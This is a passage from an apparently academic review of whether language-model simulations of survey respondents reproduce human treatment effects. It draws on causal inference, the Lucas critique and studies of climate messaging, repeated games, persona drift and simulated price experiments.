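A defender of simulated experiments could object that Argyle and colleagues defined algorithmic fidelity by relations among attitudes, not by matching the share of people who give each answer. Those relations might seem to be what one needs to predict treatment effects. By this reasoning, if people who believe that new apartments lower rents also tend to support building them, a message that spreads the belief should raise support.

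Whether changing a belief changes support for building depends on why the two are correlated. Suppose that half of the population holds the belief, and that 70% of believers and 30% of non-believers support building. A message then raises the share of believers to 75%. If the belief causes the support, overall support rises from 50% to 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%. If people instead decide to support building first and then adopt beliefs that justify it, or if loyalty to a party produces both, support stays at 50%. A survey taken before the message would show the same correlation in all three cases, so a model could reproduce it perfectly without containing any information about which explanation is true.

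More thorough tests of relations have the same limit. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) scores simulated personas separately on the distribution of each answer, the correlations between answers, and "transfer". The transfer score compares the regression slopes linking traits to outcomes in human and simulated data. A slope shows how answers differ between people who differ in a trait, but not how answers would change if something changed the trait.

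The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association questions are about which things tend to occur together, intervention questions are about what would happen if somebody changed something, and counterfactual questions are about what would have happened to the same individual under other circumstances. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) restates these levels in terms of potential outcomes. Survey correlations belong to the association level, average and conditional treatment effects to the intervention level, and individual effects to the counterfactual level.

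*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues about structural causal models, which are sets of equations that determine each variable from its causes. Under the theorem, observational data are not enough to answer questions about interventions or counterfactuals for almost all such models. Extra assumptions can make these questions answerable. In the kidney-stone example, a doctor could compare patients with stones of the same size and assume that nothing else relevant separates the two groups, but the doctor would need a basis other than the correlations for that assumption.

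In 1964, Philip Converse distinguished static constraint, or how well we can predict one of a person's attitudes from another, from dynamic constraint, or whether changing one attitude changes the other. Pattern correspondence tests something close to static constraint. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) tested dynamic constraint in experiments with ordinary Americans and political elites. They used treatments aimed at one issue, then measured opinions on that issue and on others.

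The treatments changed opinions on their targets but had almost no effect on the other issues. Only 9 of 144 tests for these spillovers were significant, and chance alone would produce about seven at the 5% level. A later note, *Errata*, corrects the average spillover from 1.4% of the direct effect to −1.7%, with a confidence interval from −8% to 6%. In one sample, attitudes in different policy areas were barely related, with an average correlation of 0.06. But in another experiment, the correlations between answers ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, so weak associations can't explain all of the results.

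Coppock and Green also suggest how attitudes could become correlated without influencing one another. In another experiment, they prompted people to be more consistent, and those who preferred smaller government then asked for less spending. Elites may hold consistent opinions partly because others are more likely to criticize them for inconsistency. If so, the correlation would come from social pressure, and an argument that changed someone's view on one issue would not change their views on the others.

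Associations can still suggest where to look for an effect, although an experiment is needed to test for it. Coppock and Green cite a study by Broockman and Kalla in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed opinions on gay rights. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt used maps of the associations between attitudes to predict where such changes would spread, before two experiments with about 3,000 people each. A simulation can also get the associations themselves wrong, as Li and Ji found when models linked climate beliefs to climate action much more strongly than people do.

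### The Lucas critique

Economists once had a similar argument. Large statistical models forecast the economy well over short periods, and government advisers also used them to simulate untried policies. Some simulations implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a model's success at forecasting was no evidence that such simulations were right.

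A simplified version of one of his examples shows why. Suppose that output rises above its trend only when inflation is higher than people expected:

output above trend (in %) = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose output rises above trend by half the amount by which inflation exceeds what people expect. If inflation has averaged 2% for years, people expect 2%, so in a year when it reaches 4%, output is 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1% above trend. An economist who plots past inflation against output finds a stable relation and can use it to make good forecasts. Suppose the government then adopts a policy of 4% inflation every year, because the relation seems to imply that this would keep output 1% above trend. People come to expect 4%, and the gain is 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0. The relation held only as long as nobody tried to exploit it. Lucas concluded that the features which make a model good at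 short-term forecasting are "unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation".

Nakajima compares silicon samples to these models but stresses that this is only an analogy. The analogy is useful because a survey match, like a good forecast, shows how a model performs while conditions stay the same. But Lucas's example depends on people adjusting their behaviour to a lasting policy change, and someone who reads a single message in a survey experiment does not have to do that.

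Unlike the economic models, language models are trained on text that contains arguments, people's reactions to them and the published results of experiments. A model may have learned something about how people respond to messages directly from this text, without inferring it from correlations between attitudes. It could then predict effects well even if it matched survey answers badly, so the four cases above are not evidence that language models predict effects poorly.

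The position paper *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* accepts that GPT-4's simulated effects correlate strongly with human ones across hundreds of comparisons, including some from after the model's training ended. It still objects to replacing human participants, because the same answers could come from patterns recalled from the training text, compliance with the persona prompt or real interaction between simulated people. These processes might respond differently to a new treatment, and a good fit doesn't show which of them produced the answers. This is a serious objection for a researcher who wants to explain behaviour. A researcher who only wants a forecast can reasonably put some trust in a model without knowing how it works, but only if it has a record of predicting effects well.

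## What happens when both kinds of accuracy are measured on the same simulations?

The survey-file simulator is hypothetical, and no real language model ignores its prompt so completely. To find out whether real models match people's answers but get treatment effects wrong, a researcher needs an experiment on people and a simulation of the same people under the same conditions. *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (Li and Ji, 2026) makes this comparison using one of the largest experiments in climate psychology.

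### The climate experiment and its simulation

The experiment tested eleven interventions, which were short texts and tasks meant to make people care more about climate change. Some participants read that 99% of climate scientists agree that human activity is the main cause of global warming. Others read that concern was growing in their country, or wrote a letter for a child to open in 25 years. The control group read a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration* (Doell, Todorova and colleagues, 2024) describes the data.

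Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how accurate four statements about climate change were and how much they supported nine climate policies. In a final test of behaviour, participants could plant up to eight real trees. For each tree, they had to go through a page of 60 numbers and pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit.

The interventions had little effect. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports that they raised belief in climate change by at most 2.3 points and policy support by at most 2.6. None increased tree planting, and several reduced it.

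Li and Ji simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each persona prompt gave the person's age, gender, country, education, household appliances, perceived social status and political orientation, along with their estimate of how many climate scientists believe that humans are changing the climate. If the real person had received an intervention, the prompt also included its text. Prompts for the control group left out the Dickens passage that the real control participants had read.

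The researchers then calculated the ATE of each intervention on each outcome in each country, once from the simulated answers and once from the human ones. The ATE error is the absolute difference between the two estimates. They converted the number of trees to a scale from 0 to 100, so one tree equals 12.5 points.

### Individual answers and average effects

The models reproduced average attitudes reasonably well. Their mean errors were at most 6.7 points for belief and 8.6 for policy support. For tree planting, GPT-4o-mini overestimated the average by 13.6 points and Gemini by 7.9, while Claude underestimated it by 12.8. All three models' responses varied less than human responses on every outcome.

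For comparison, Li and Ji predicted the same answers with linear regression and with lasso, a variant of regression that drops weak predictors. The table gives errors in points, and lower is better:

| | Linear regression | Lasso | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual error, all outcomes | 22.96 | 23.65 | 24.25 | 24.53 | 26.11 |
| ATE error, all outcomes | 4.37 | 4.29 | 9.39 | 8.72 | 9.14 |
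| ATE error, belief | 3.04 | 3.01 | 7.80 | 6.47 | 12.51 |
| ATE error, policy support | 2.90 | 2.88 | 5.86 | 3.34 | 6.47 |
| ATE error, tree planting | 7.16 | 6.97 | 14.51 | 16.35 | 8.43 |

On average, the language models' individual error was 1.07 times that of the two regressions, but their ATE error was 2.10 times as large. A researcher who looked only at individual answers would have concluded that the models were almost as good as a conventional method, and would have missed the much larger error in their estimated treatment effects.

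But similar individual errors are weaker evidence of realism than they seem, because all of these methods predict individuals badly. The average participant planted 5.2 of the eight trees, and about half planted all eight. Guessing that everyone plants eight would give an individual error of 100 × (1 − 5.2/8) = 35 points, lower than the regressions' 40 to 42 and the models' 41 to 43. The evidence that the models are realistic is stronger for belief and policy support, where their individual errors were 15 to 18 points.

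The models mostly overestimated the effects on attitudes. Li and Ji break down the results for GPT-4o-mini by type of intervention. The model overestimated effects on belief most for the four interventions that ask people to imagine or feel something, such as the letter to a child or a gloomy account of the future. Its average overestimate for these was 10 points, although the most effective intervention of any type raised people's belief by only 2.3 points. The average overestimate was 8.1 points for three interventions that offer facts or reasons, and 3.3 points for four that appeal to social norms, patriotism or moral values.

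Li and Ji suggest that an argument persuades mostly through its text, whereas a request to imagine the future works through an experience that leaves little trace in text. The simulation also left out much of the task because its respondents could return only ratings. They read the instructions for the letter but never wrote one.

### Prompts that helped with one and not the other

To improve the simulations, Li and Ji next tested five additions to the prompt on 5,093 people from the control group and used individual error to choose two for the full comparison. A careful researcher without any treated participants would have to choose this way too.

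One of the two was few-shot prompting, in which each persona's prompt included the characteristics and real answers of six similar people from the same country and condition. The other was theory-guided reasoning, based on a theory that people's values shape their beliefs about the environment, and that these beliefs create a sense of obligation, which leads to action. The model inferred the persona's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before answering the questions.

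In the test on the control group, few-shot prompting lowered the individual error from 23.8 to 22.9 points, the lowest of the five methods. Theory-guided reasoning left it at 23.8. For GPT-4o-mini, few-shot prompting also raised the rank correlation between simulated and real countries from about 0.39 to 0.65, so the simulation ranked countries by climate concern much more accurately.

The results for treatment effects were almost the reverse. Few-shot prompting increased the ATE error in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, it raised Claude's error from 8.4 to 44.2 points and Gemini's from 16.4 to 36.7. Theory-guided reasoning reduced the error in eight of the nine. With GPT-4o-mini, the error fell from 7.8 to 3.9 points for belief, from 5.9 to 3.5 for policy support and from 14.5 to 8.7 for tree planting.

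Few-shot prompting made most of the effect estimates less accurate, which is surprising because the prompts for a treated persona included example answers from people who had received the same treatment.

Li and Ji repeated the comparison on two other experiments. The first, run in 12 countries by Spampatti and colleagues, tested six ways to make people more resistant to climate disinformation. The second, run in 27 countries by Većkalov and colleagues, tested two messages about the scientific consensus.

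| Experiment | Prompt | Individual error | ATE error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Plain | 28.07 | 26.52 |
| Disinformation | Few-shot | 21.09 | 19.28 |
| Disinformation | Theory-guided | 29.70 | 4.31 |
| Consensus | Plain | 10.74 | 3.20 |
| Consensus | Few-shot | 10.73 | 3.22 |
| Consensus | Theory-guided | 11.51 | 2.91 |

In both experiments, the prompt with the largest individual-level error had the smallest ATE error, though the ATE errors in the consensus experiment were so similar that their order means little. In the disinformation experiment, few-shot prompting reduced both errors, so matching individuals better does not always make the effect estimates less accurate. The language models did worse than regression on both measures in the disinformation experiment and about as well as regression in the consensus experiment.

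Theory-guided reasoning may have reduced error simply by making the simulation less responsive to the treatment text. When true effects are close to zero, any change that does this will reduce error, whether or not it improves predictions of how people respond. For interventions that offer facts or reasons, the theory-guided prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's overestimate from 8.1 to 2.7 points for belief and from 5.5 to 0.6 points for policy support. An experiment with some large effects would show whether the prompt made the model more accurate or only made it predict smaller effects.

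### Attitudes and behaviour

Many people who worry about the climate do little about it. In the human data, the correlation between belief and the number of trees planted was only 0.11. Li and Ji found a much closer connection in GPT-4o-mini's answers, although they had simulated the outcomes separately:

| Source of answers | Correlation between belief and tree planting |
|---|---|
| People | 0.11 |
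| Plain prompt | 0.39 |
| Few-shot prompt | 0.49 |
| Theory-guided prompt | 0.75 |

The theory-guided prompt, which gave the most accurate treatment effect estimates, was therefore the least accurate on a relation between attitudes and behaviour. In at least some of these comparisons, ranking the three prompts by Argyle and colleagues' pattern correspondence would have reversed their ranking by average ATE error.

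The stronger correlation could arise even if the model represents the link between attitudes and behaviour correctly. Li and Ji ran the models at temperature 0, so an answer depended almost entirely on the prompt, whereas real people with the same profile differ for many other reasons. Suppose that a single trait in the profile explains 20% of the variation in belief and 5% of the variation in tree planting, and that nothing else connects the two. The correlation among real people would be √(0.20 × 0.05) = 0.10. A simulation that gave every persona the average answers of real people with the same profile would have a correlation of 1, because it would leave out all other variation.

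This argument does not apply to the effects, which are averages over many people. In the simulations with the theory-guided prompt, the effects on belief and tree planting had a correlation of 0.82, so interventions with larger effects on belief usually had larger effects on tree planting too. The corresponding human correlation was −0.03. Noise in the single-country estimates would pull the human correlation towards zero, but attitudes and behaviour also diverged in the worldwide results. The intervention that increased belief most and the one that increased policy support most both appeared to reduce tree planting.

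Li and Ji think that language models simulate people as more consistent than they are because people usually write about their actions as if they had reasons for them. Another possible explanation is the length of the interventions. Vlasceanu and colleagues noticed that the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest. According to Doell and colleagues, the median participant spent 346 seconds on the letter to a child and 12 seconds on the message about scientific consensus. People who have spent six minutes on a letter may not want to search through pages of numbers. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time spent, five interventions had a positive effect on tree planting. A simulated respondent has no such time limit, so it could correctly predict the influence of attitudes and still miss the effect of a long task.

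The researchers tried to weaken the connection by changing GPT-4o-mini's instructions for three of the interventions. Telling it to infer attitudes and behaviour separately did not consistently improve its estimates for tree planting. They also told it that behaviour often changes less than attitudes do, or more slowly. This lowered the error by about an eighth for the message about scientific consensus and barely changed it for the message about growing concern. For a letter from one's future self, the error more than tripled because the model went from overestimating the effect to underestimating it.

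Another test reversed the intervention messages. In the reversed consensus message, for example, 99% of scientists attributed warming mainly to natural cycles. This reduced the overestimates for belief by 1.1 to 4.5 points. Li and Ji still compared the results with people's reactions to the original messages, so the smaller errors show only that the simulated effects shrank. That is some evidence that the model was responding to the messages' content. Its estimates for tree planting changed less coherently.

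### Was the comparison fair?

The regressions had an advantage over the language models because their training data included treated people. In their methods section, Li and Ji describe a separate regression for each condition, fitted directly to the answers people gave after that intervention. In the note to their results table, however, they describe regressions fitted to the combined records from all twelve conditions. If those regressions did not include the intervention as a predictor, they would predict nearly the same average in every condition, and therefore almost no effect.

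Either way, the comparison does not show that regression could have forecast the effects of an untested intervention. If the regressions learned from each condition, they had information that a researcher would not have in advance. If they ignored the conditions, their ATE error was low mainly because "no effect" was a good guess in this experiment. The survey-file simulator always predicts no effect, so it would probably have had a lower ATE error than all three language models here, but it would not help anyone choose among the interventions.

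Vlasceanu and colleagues describe a related study in which academics and members of the public forecast the American results. The academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group could accurately predict the effects on behaviour (tree planting) when compared with simple rules such as "no effect".

The persona prompts may also contain effects of the treatment, because Doell and colleagues asked people for background information after the intervention. Someone who has just read that 99% of climate scientists agree will probably give a higher estimate of that percentage, and Li and Ji put this estimate in the persona prompt. The simulated person could therefore be partly persuaded by the consensus message before reading it.

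The effects measured in humans may also be biased. Only 63% of the people assigned to write to a child were in the final data, compared with 74% of the control group. If those who dropped out cared less about the climate than those who stayed, the experiment overstated the letter's effect on attitudes, and GPT-4o-mini's overestimate for this intervention was even larger than it appears.

All three models were small versions, and none is current. Li and Ji used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, but only to write the altered messages. They did no fine-tuning, and say that larger, newer or specially trained models might give different results. The study is therefore good evidence that a simulation can reproduce answers much more accurately than treatment effects, but we can't infer much from it about the size of that gap in the best models of late 2026.

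### How much of the error is noise?

On average, each country had about 59,508 / (62 × 12) = 80 people in each condition. The human effects for single countries are therefore imprecise, and even a perfect forecast would appear to be wrong. If σ is the standard deviation of people's answers and n is the number of people in each condition, the ATE error of a perfect forecast would on average be about

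√(2/π) × σ × √(2/n) = 0.126 × σ, for n = 80

The linear regression's individual errors give a rough lower limit for σ, because an average absolute error is never larger than the corresponding standard deviation:

| Outcome | Lower limit for σ | ATE error from noise alone | ATE error, linear regression | ATE error, average of three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 15.3 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 8.9 |
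| Policy support | 13.9 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Tree planting | 39.7 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 13.1 |

Noise must contribute more than these figures suggest, because they are lower limits and some countries had far fewer people than average. Tanzania had only 104, or fewer than nine per condition. Much of the regressions' ATE error could therefore come from noise in the human data.

But noise can't explain why the language models did worse. It adds to the measured error of every method compared with the same human effects, and it increases small errors proportionally more than large ones. So if anything, it made the language models look better relative to the regressions.

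Most of GPT-4o-mini's error on attitudes was a consistent overestimate, which supports the same conclusion. Across all eleven interventions, it overestimated effects by an average of about 7.1 points for belief and 5.2 for policy support, compared with absolute errors of 7.8 and 5.9. Chance makes some measured human effects too high and others too low, so its influence largely cancels out when we average the signed errors.

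Noise is a bigger problem for Li and Ji's comparison between countries, which tested whether the models estimated effects more accurately in the countries where they predicted individuals better. The rank correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 0.22 for belief, 0.15 for policy support and 0.11 for tree planting. Of the ten countries with the lowest individual error, only Chile, China and Portugal were also among the ten with the lowest ATE error. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 62 countries would share between one and two names on average.

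Random error in one of two measures weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(share of the variation in ATE error that is not noise)

If half of the variation between countries in ATE error were noise, a true correlation of 0.14 would appear as 0.10. Noise would have to make up 96% of the variation to reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.10, so noise alone is unlikely to be hiding a strong relation. But a correlation of 0.10 across 62 countries has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.34, so given both sources of uncertainty, the true relation could be moderate.

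Individual error is also a questionable measure of how well a model represents a country, because it tends to be low wherever people mostly agree and their answers are easy to guess. Consistent with this, Li and Ji found that the changes in individual error from better prompts depended mainly on a country's average answer and on how hard its people were to predict in the first place.

The finding that country matters more for errors in treatment effects than for errors in individual answers has a similar weakness. Differences between countries accounted for about 1% of the variation in individual error and 12% to 16% of the variation in ATE error. But all eleven effects in a country use the same control group, so an unusual control group shifts all of them together. This would look like a difference between countries even if the models were equally accurate everywhere.

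Giving more weight to countries with precise estimates would reduce these problems. An earlier version of Li and Ji's paper mentions precision-weighted analyses but does not describe any in its statistical methods, and the July 2026 version reports none. The objection about noise therefore still applies to the comparison between countries. The finding that the models overestimate effects on attitudes does not depend on that comparison.

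### Personas in a repeated game

Nakajima looked at average behaviour and a treatment effect in a different setting, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player always earns more in a round by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Players who expect more rounds have more reason to cooperate, since the other player can reward them later.

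GPT-4.1 played with sixteen persona prompts, which covered every combination of two age ranges and three pairs of opposing traits: agreeable or competitive, patient or impulsive, and risk-averse or risk-seeking. The treatment raised the chance of another round from 10% to 90%, and Nakajima tested it with two wordings of the instructions. The table shows how often the personas cooperated in the first round:

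| Instructions | 10% chance of another round | 90% chance | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.349 | 0.432 | +0.083 | −0.171 to +0.330 |
| Reworded and moved sentence | 0.427 | 0.505 | +0.078 | −0.181 to +0.330 |

Three of the four averages fell inside the accepted range of 0.36 to 0.63, which Nakajima had registered in advance, and the fourth missed it by 0.011. That range limits the effect to ±0.27, and the data narrowed it down hardly more than that. The estimates are imprecise partly because each persona played only six games per condition, but this imprecision doesn't show that the effect is wrong. Nakajima had no human experiment with the same rules and payoffs for comparison, so the study can't show whether people would have responded differently.

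The averages also combined two very different groups of personas. The eight with mostly cooperative traits cooperated in 62% to 87% of cases, depending on the condition, and the other eight in 8% to 18%. Nakajima does not claim that human players differ less from one another.

The clearest result came from GPT-4.1 without a persona. Nakajima slightly reworded the sentence giving the probability of another round, without changing the probability, and moved it elsewhere in the instructions. Cooperation rose from 0 of 40 choices to 37 of 40. If a researcher had used the old instructions for the control group and the new ones for the treatment group, the simulated experiment would have shown an effect of more than 90 percentage points, even though both groups had the same information about the game. Because the wording and position changed together, the test doesn't show which of them mattered.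 In a separate set of one-round games, changes of wording had almost no effect on average.

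## Why can a simulated experiment give the wrong effect?

A simulated effect can be distorted because the model is sensitive to wording, as in Nakajima's game, or because it ties behaviour too closely to attitudes. The treatment text can also change traits of the simulated person that the persona prompt leaves unstated, which Lin and colleagues (2026) call user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention*. The treatment and control groups then contain different people, even when the researcher uses the same persona prompts for both.

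### How the treatment changes the person

In an experiment with real people, every participant has an income, a home and a voting history before random assignment. A simulated person has only the characteristics in the persona prompt, and the model infers the rest from everything in its context, including the treatment. If the prompt describes a 45-year-old woman and then adds a message about high rents, the model may answer as a woman who tends to come across such messages, who is more likely than average to rent. That inference would be reasonable for ordinary text, but it is a mistake in an experiment because the researcher decided who would read the message.

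Let L stand for the traits that the prompt states, X for the traits it leaves out, and A for the condition, with 1 for the message and 0 for no message. The researcher wants to know the average answer if one fixed mix of people received condition a:

E[Y(a) | L] = Σ E[Y(a) | X, L] × P(X | L), summed over the unstated traits X

The simulation instead produces

E[Y | A = a, L] = Σ E[Y(a) | X, L] × P(X | A = a, L)

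The two expressions differ only in the last factor. With real people, random assignment makes P(X | A = 1, L) and P(X | A = 0, L) equal, apart from chance. A researcher can also assign simulated people at random, but the model fills in their missing traits after it has processed the treatment, so random assignment cannot balance those traits.

The zoning example shows how a message with no effect can appear to have one. As before, 40% of renters and 16% of homeowners want to limit local zoning rules. Suppose the message changes nobody's mind, but leads the model to assume that 75% of the simulated people rent instead of 50%:

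| | Share who rent | Support among renters | Support among homeowners | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the message | 50% | 40% | 16% | 28% |
| With the message | 75% | 40% | 16% | 34% |

The simulated experiment therefore shows an effect of six points.

Drift can also hide an effect. If the message raised support by six points in both groups, to 46% among renters and 22% among everyone else, but also lowered the share of renters in the simulated population to 25%, overall support would be 0.25 × 46% + 0.75 × 22% = 28%, and the message would seem to have no effect.

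Lin and colleagues separate the two parts of a simulated effect. Let μ(a, b) be the average answer under condition a of the people whom the model imagines under condition b. The simulation shows μ(1, 1) − μ(0, 0), and the part due to drift is

drift = ½ × [μ(1, 1) − μ(1, 0)] + ½ × [μ(0, 1) − μ(0, 0)]

In the table, both brackets equal 34 − 28 = 6 points, so subtracting the drift leaves an effect of zero. The result is the effect on a fixed simulated population, an equal mix of the two that the model generated. It could still differ from the effect on real people.

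### Questions whose answers should not change

A researcher can't observe the traits that a model has assumed, but can ask about them. Lin and colleagues use negative control outcomes, which are questions whose answers the treatment should not change. For example, reading a message about rents should not immediately change whether someone rents or owns their home. If 50% of the simulated people say they rent in one condition and 75% in the other, the assumed traits have drifted, with a total variation distance of 0.25 between the conditions.

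They tried this in a simulated survey and in simulated conversations. The survey personas had only an age and a sex, taken from real respondents in OpinionQA. In one condition, the prompt included a statement that many people consider border security a top concern. In the other, the statement was that immigrants contribute to the economy and that enforcement should matter less than reform. The researchers then asked the model whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high or low priority for the government. They also asked about the persona's citizenship, race, party, ideology and views on five other issues, such as gun violence and the cost of health care, using separate branches of the conversation so that no answer could influence another.

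In the conversations, a simulated user asked an AI assistant to recommend a book or a film. The researchers told the assistant to praise or criticize a specific title, and after several exchanges the user rated how likely they were to read or watch it. The control questions covered the same four personal characteristics and whether the user had already heard of the title.

Six models simulated the people: Gemma-4-31B, the much smaller Gemma-3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B, two versions of Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash. Answers to the control questions differed substantially between conditions across models and settings. In the survey, this drift was far larger for Gemma-3-4B than for the other models, which all drifted by similar amounts. In the film conversations, Gemma-3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B hardly drifted.

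Chance explains little of this for most of the models. The researchers ran 100 personas 30 times each in both conditions, and on an evenly split yes-or-no question, two independent sets of 3,000 answers would differ by a total variation distance of only about 0.01. But for Gemini 3 Flash, they ran ten personas five times each, and two sets of 50 answers would differ by about 0.08 even without drift.

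Some control questions are better than others. Reading a paragraph can't change a person's race, but it might change how much they worry about terrorism, which was one of the five other issues. Coppock and Green's experiments make this less of a concern, since changing opinions on one issue hardly affected others. More seriously, a control question can miss drift in an unrelated trait. In the book conversations, some models' demographic answers barely differed between conditions, yet the estimated effect still changed when the researchers specified more traits. So a large distance on a question like race is strong evidence of drift, but a small one doesn't rule it out.

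Lin and colleagues suspect that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring who would be having a given conversation. They cite the film conversations, in which the two models that drifted least also recalled their own personas worst when questioned afterward. But Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, drifted most in the survey. With six models and mixed results, the link to capability is only a guess.

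### Specifying the missing traits

The obvious remedy is to state the traits that the model would otherwise infer. Lin and colleagues ask the simulated person about a trait, add the answer to the persona prompt in both conditions, and measure the drift again. They repeat this in small steps because long prompts can make models less reliable. In the survey, they began with region, income, education, marital status and religion. They then used 20 questions chosen for the topic, such as whether the person works in an industry that employs many immigrants, how often they worry about crime and which cable news channel they watch.

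Drift in the survey eventually fell, but for several models, including Gemma-3 and Qwen3, it first rose as the researchers added region, income, education and marital status, the kind of facts silicon samples usually contain. Adding religion then lowered drift in many of the models, and adding topic-specific questions lowered it further until it levelled off.

Fixing a fact about a person, such as their income, could make the two groups less alike. Suppose one of the statements makes the model picture someone richer and more urban. Higher income makes the person seem more Republican and city life makes them seem more Democratic, so the two assumptions cancel out in the answers about party. If the researcher fixes income, only the assumption about city life remains, and the groups' answers about party move apart.

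The remedy worked less reliably in the conversations. It clearly reduced drift for Gemma-4-31B with both books and films, for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-3-4B with books, and for both versions of Qwen3 with films. It made little or no difference for GPT-OSS-20B.

The estimated treatment effects changed during the first few steps and then settled. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that drift had biased the original estimates. That is plausible, but every added fact also changes the prompt in other ways, and they had no human experiment with the same treatments for comparison. They showed that the two groups became more alike, which a valid comparison needs, but not that the estimates came closer to the effects on people. For example, Gemini 3 Flash's estimated effect in the survey started near zero and ended at zero. The researchers attribute this mainly to Google's training the model to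 be neutral on sensitive topics, which balancing the groups cannot correct for.

Adding traits may also change the population as a whole. With Gemma-4-31B, answers to some control questions shifted in both conditions as the survey personas became more detailed. The groups were then comparable with each other but no longer represented the original population.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) offers some evidence from human data that the choice of traits matters. In its experiments, simulated participants in a social media debate read other people's messages and revised their own positions. Their revisions showed no statistically significant difference from human ones only when the prompt gave them realistic starting positions. This result supports Lin and colleagues' advice to add facts relevant to the topic instead of relying on demographics,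 although finding no significant difference is weaker than showing that the revisions matched.

### Price and the simulated shopper

An earlier paper, *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025), which first circulated in 2023, compares a simulated experiment with a human one. Gui and Toubia asked 1,000 Americans whether they would buy each of 40 grocery products, and kept the answers of 991. They chose each price at random from eleven levels, from zero to twice the regular price. They also asked GPT-4o-mini the same question 50 times for every product and price. Among people, demand fell steadily as the price rose. The simulated demand curve was shaped like an upside-down U, so over part of the range a higher price made the simulated shoppers more likely to buy. The shape remained when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero.

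They then had the model fill in facts that the prompt did not mention. When the current price was higher, the model filled in a higher price for the shopper's last purchase, a higher price for a competing brand and a longer shelf life for the product. Such correlations are realistic, since a shop that charges a lot for one cola probably charges a lot for the others, but an experiment is supposed to change one price and keep everything else the same.

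The price the shopper paid last time is the clearest case of drift, because today's price can't change it. The expiry date is a less clear case, because a real shopper who sees very cheap yogurt might also suspect that it is about to expire, and that suspicion would be part of the price's effect on people.

It is also unclear how much of the curve's shape these correlations explain. If past and competing prices rise along with the current price, a high price seems less expensive and a low one less of a bargain. That would flatten the curve, but it would not obviously make people buy more as the price rises. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) repeated the simulation with GPT-4o and found another possible reason. The model's written reasoning described a price of zero as a probable mistake, and the model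 declined to buy. A similar response to other very low prices could account for the rising part of the curve, although a model's written reasoning does not always show what produced its answer.

Adding demographic personas to the prompt improved Gui and Toubia's simulated demand curve but didn't fully correct it. When they also specified a price of $8.26 for a competing cola, the simulated shoppers always bought Coca-Cola at that price or less and never bought it at a higher price. Real shoppers often don't know what the other brand costs. Gui and Toubia call the simulated shoppers' behavior focalism, which means giving too much weight to whatever the question mentions.

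They also added traits one step at a time, using a second panel of people who had answered the same questions about prices. The error is the average gap between the simulated and human probabilities of buying, over all products and prices:

| Traits in the persona prompt | Number of traits | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 14 | 0.225 |
| Plus how easily the person spends money | 15 | 0.097 |
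| Plus patience (two measures) | 17 | 0.099 |
| Plus aversion to risk | 18 | 0.141 |
| Plus seven more traits, from aversion to losses to environmental attitudes | 25 | 0.203 |
| Plus five personality traits | 30 | 0.193 |

Adding one relevant trait to the prompt cut the error by more than half, but adding ten more reversed most of that improvement. A statistician can usually adjust human data for many characteristics after the experiment without affecting anyone's answers, whereas in a simulation the model reads each characteristic before it answers. Gui and Toubia suggest that focalism explains why the later traits increased the error, but they did not test this against other explanations, such as prompt length.

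### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous prompt. "The product is priced at $12. Would you buy it?" could mean either what shoppers do where the price happens to be $12 or what they would do if somebody set it to $12. In Judea Pearl's notation, the first is P(Y | price) and the second is P(Y | do(price)). The right answers differ, so no model can get both right from the same prompt, however capable it is. This argument is sound, but it doesn't establish which question a particular model will answer. Gui and Toubia expect it to be the first, because most training text describes the world as it is and little of it describes experiments.

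*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) tested a related idea by training language models on artificial worlds where, as with the kidney stones, the association between two things had the opposite sign from the causal effect. When the context contained only observational data, the models got the direction of the effect backwards in 29 of 50 worlds. When it contained only the results of interventions, they got the direction right in 41 of 50. Training on a larger share of interventions did not correct the direction, but removing the observational data from the context did. The models had evidently learned something about the effects but did not use it when the context contained observational data. Xun's worlds contain no personas or human opinions, so the results make Gui and Toubia's explanation more credible but do not confirm it for simulated shoppers.

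If the problem is ambiguity, the researcher can remove it by describing the experiment in the prompt. In their revised prompt, Gui and Toubia told the model that the price is drawn at random between a stated minimum and maximum, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the draw. This reduced the error for every OpenAI model they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, with reductions ranging from 1% to more than 60%.

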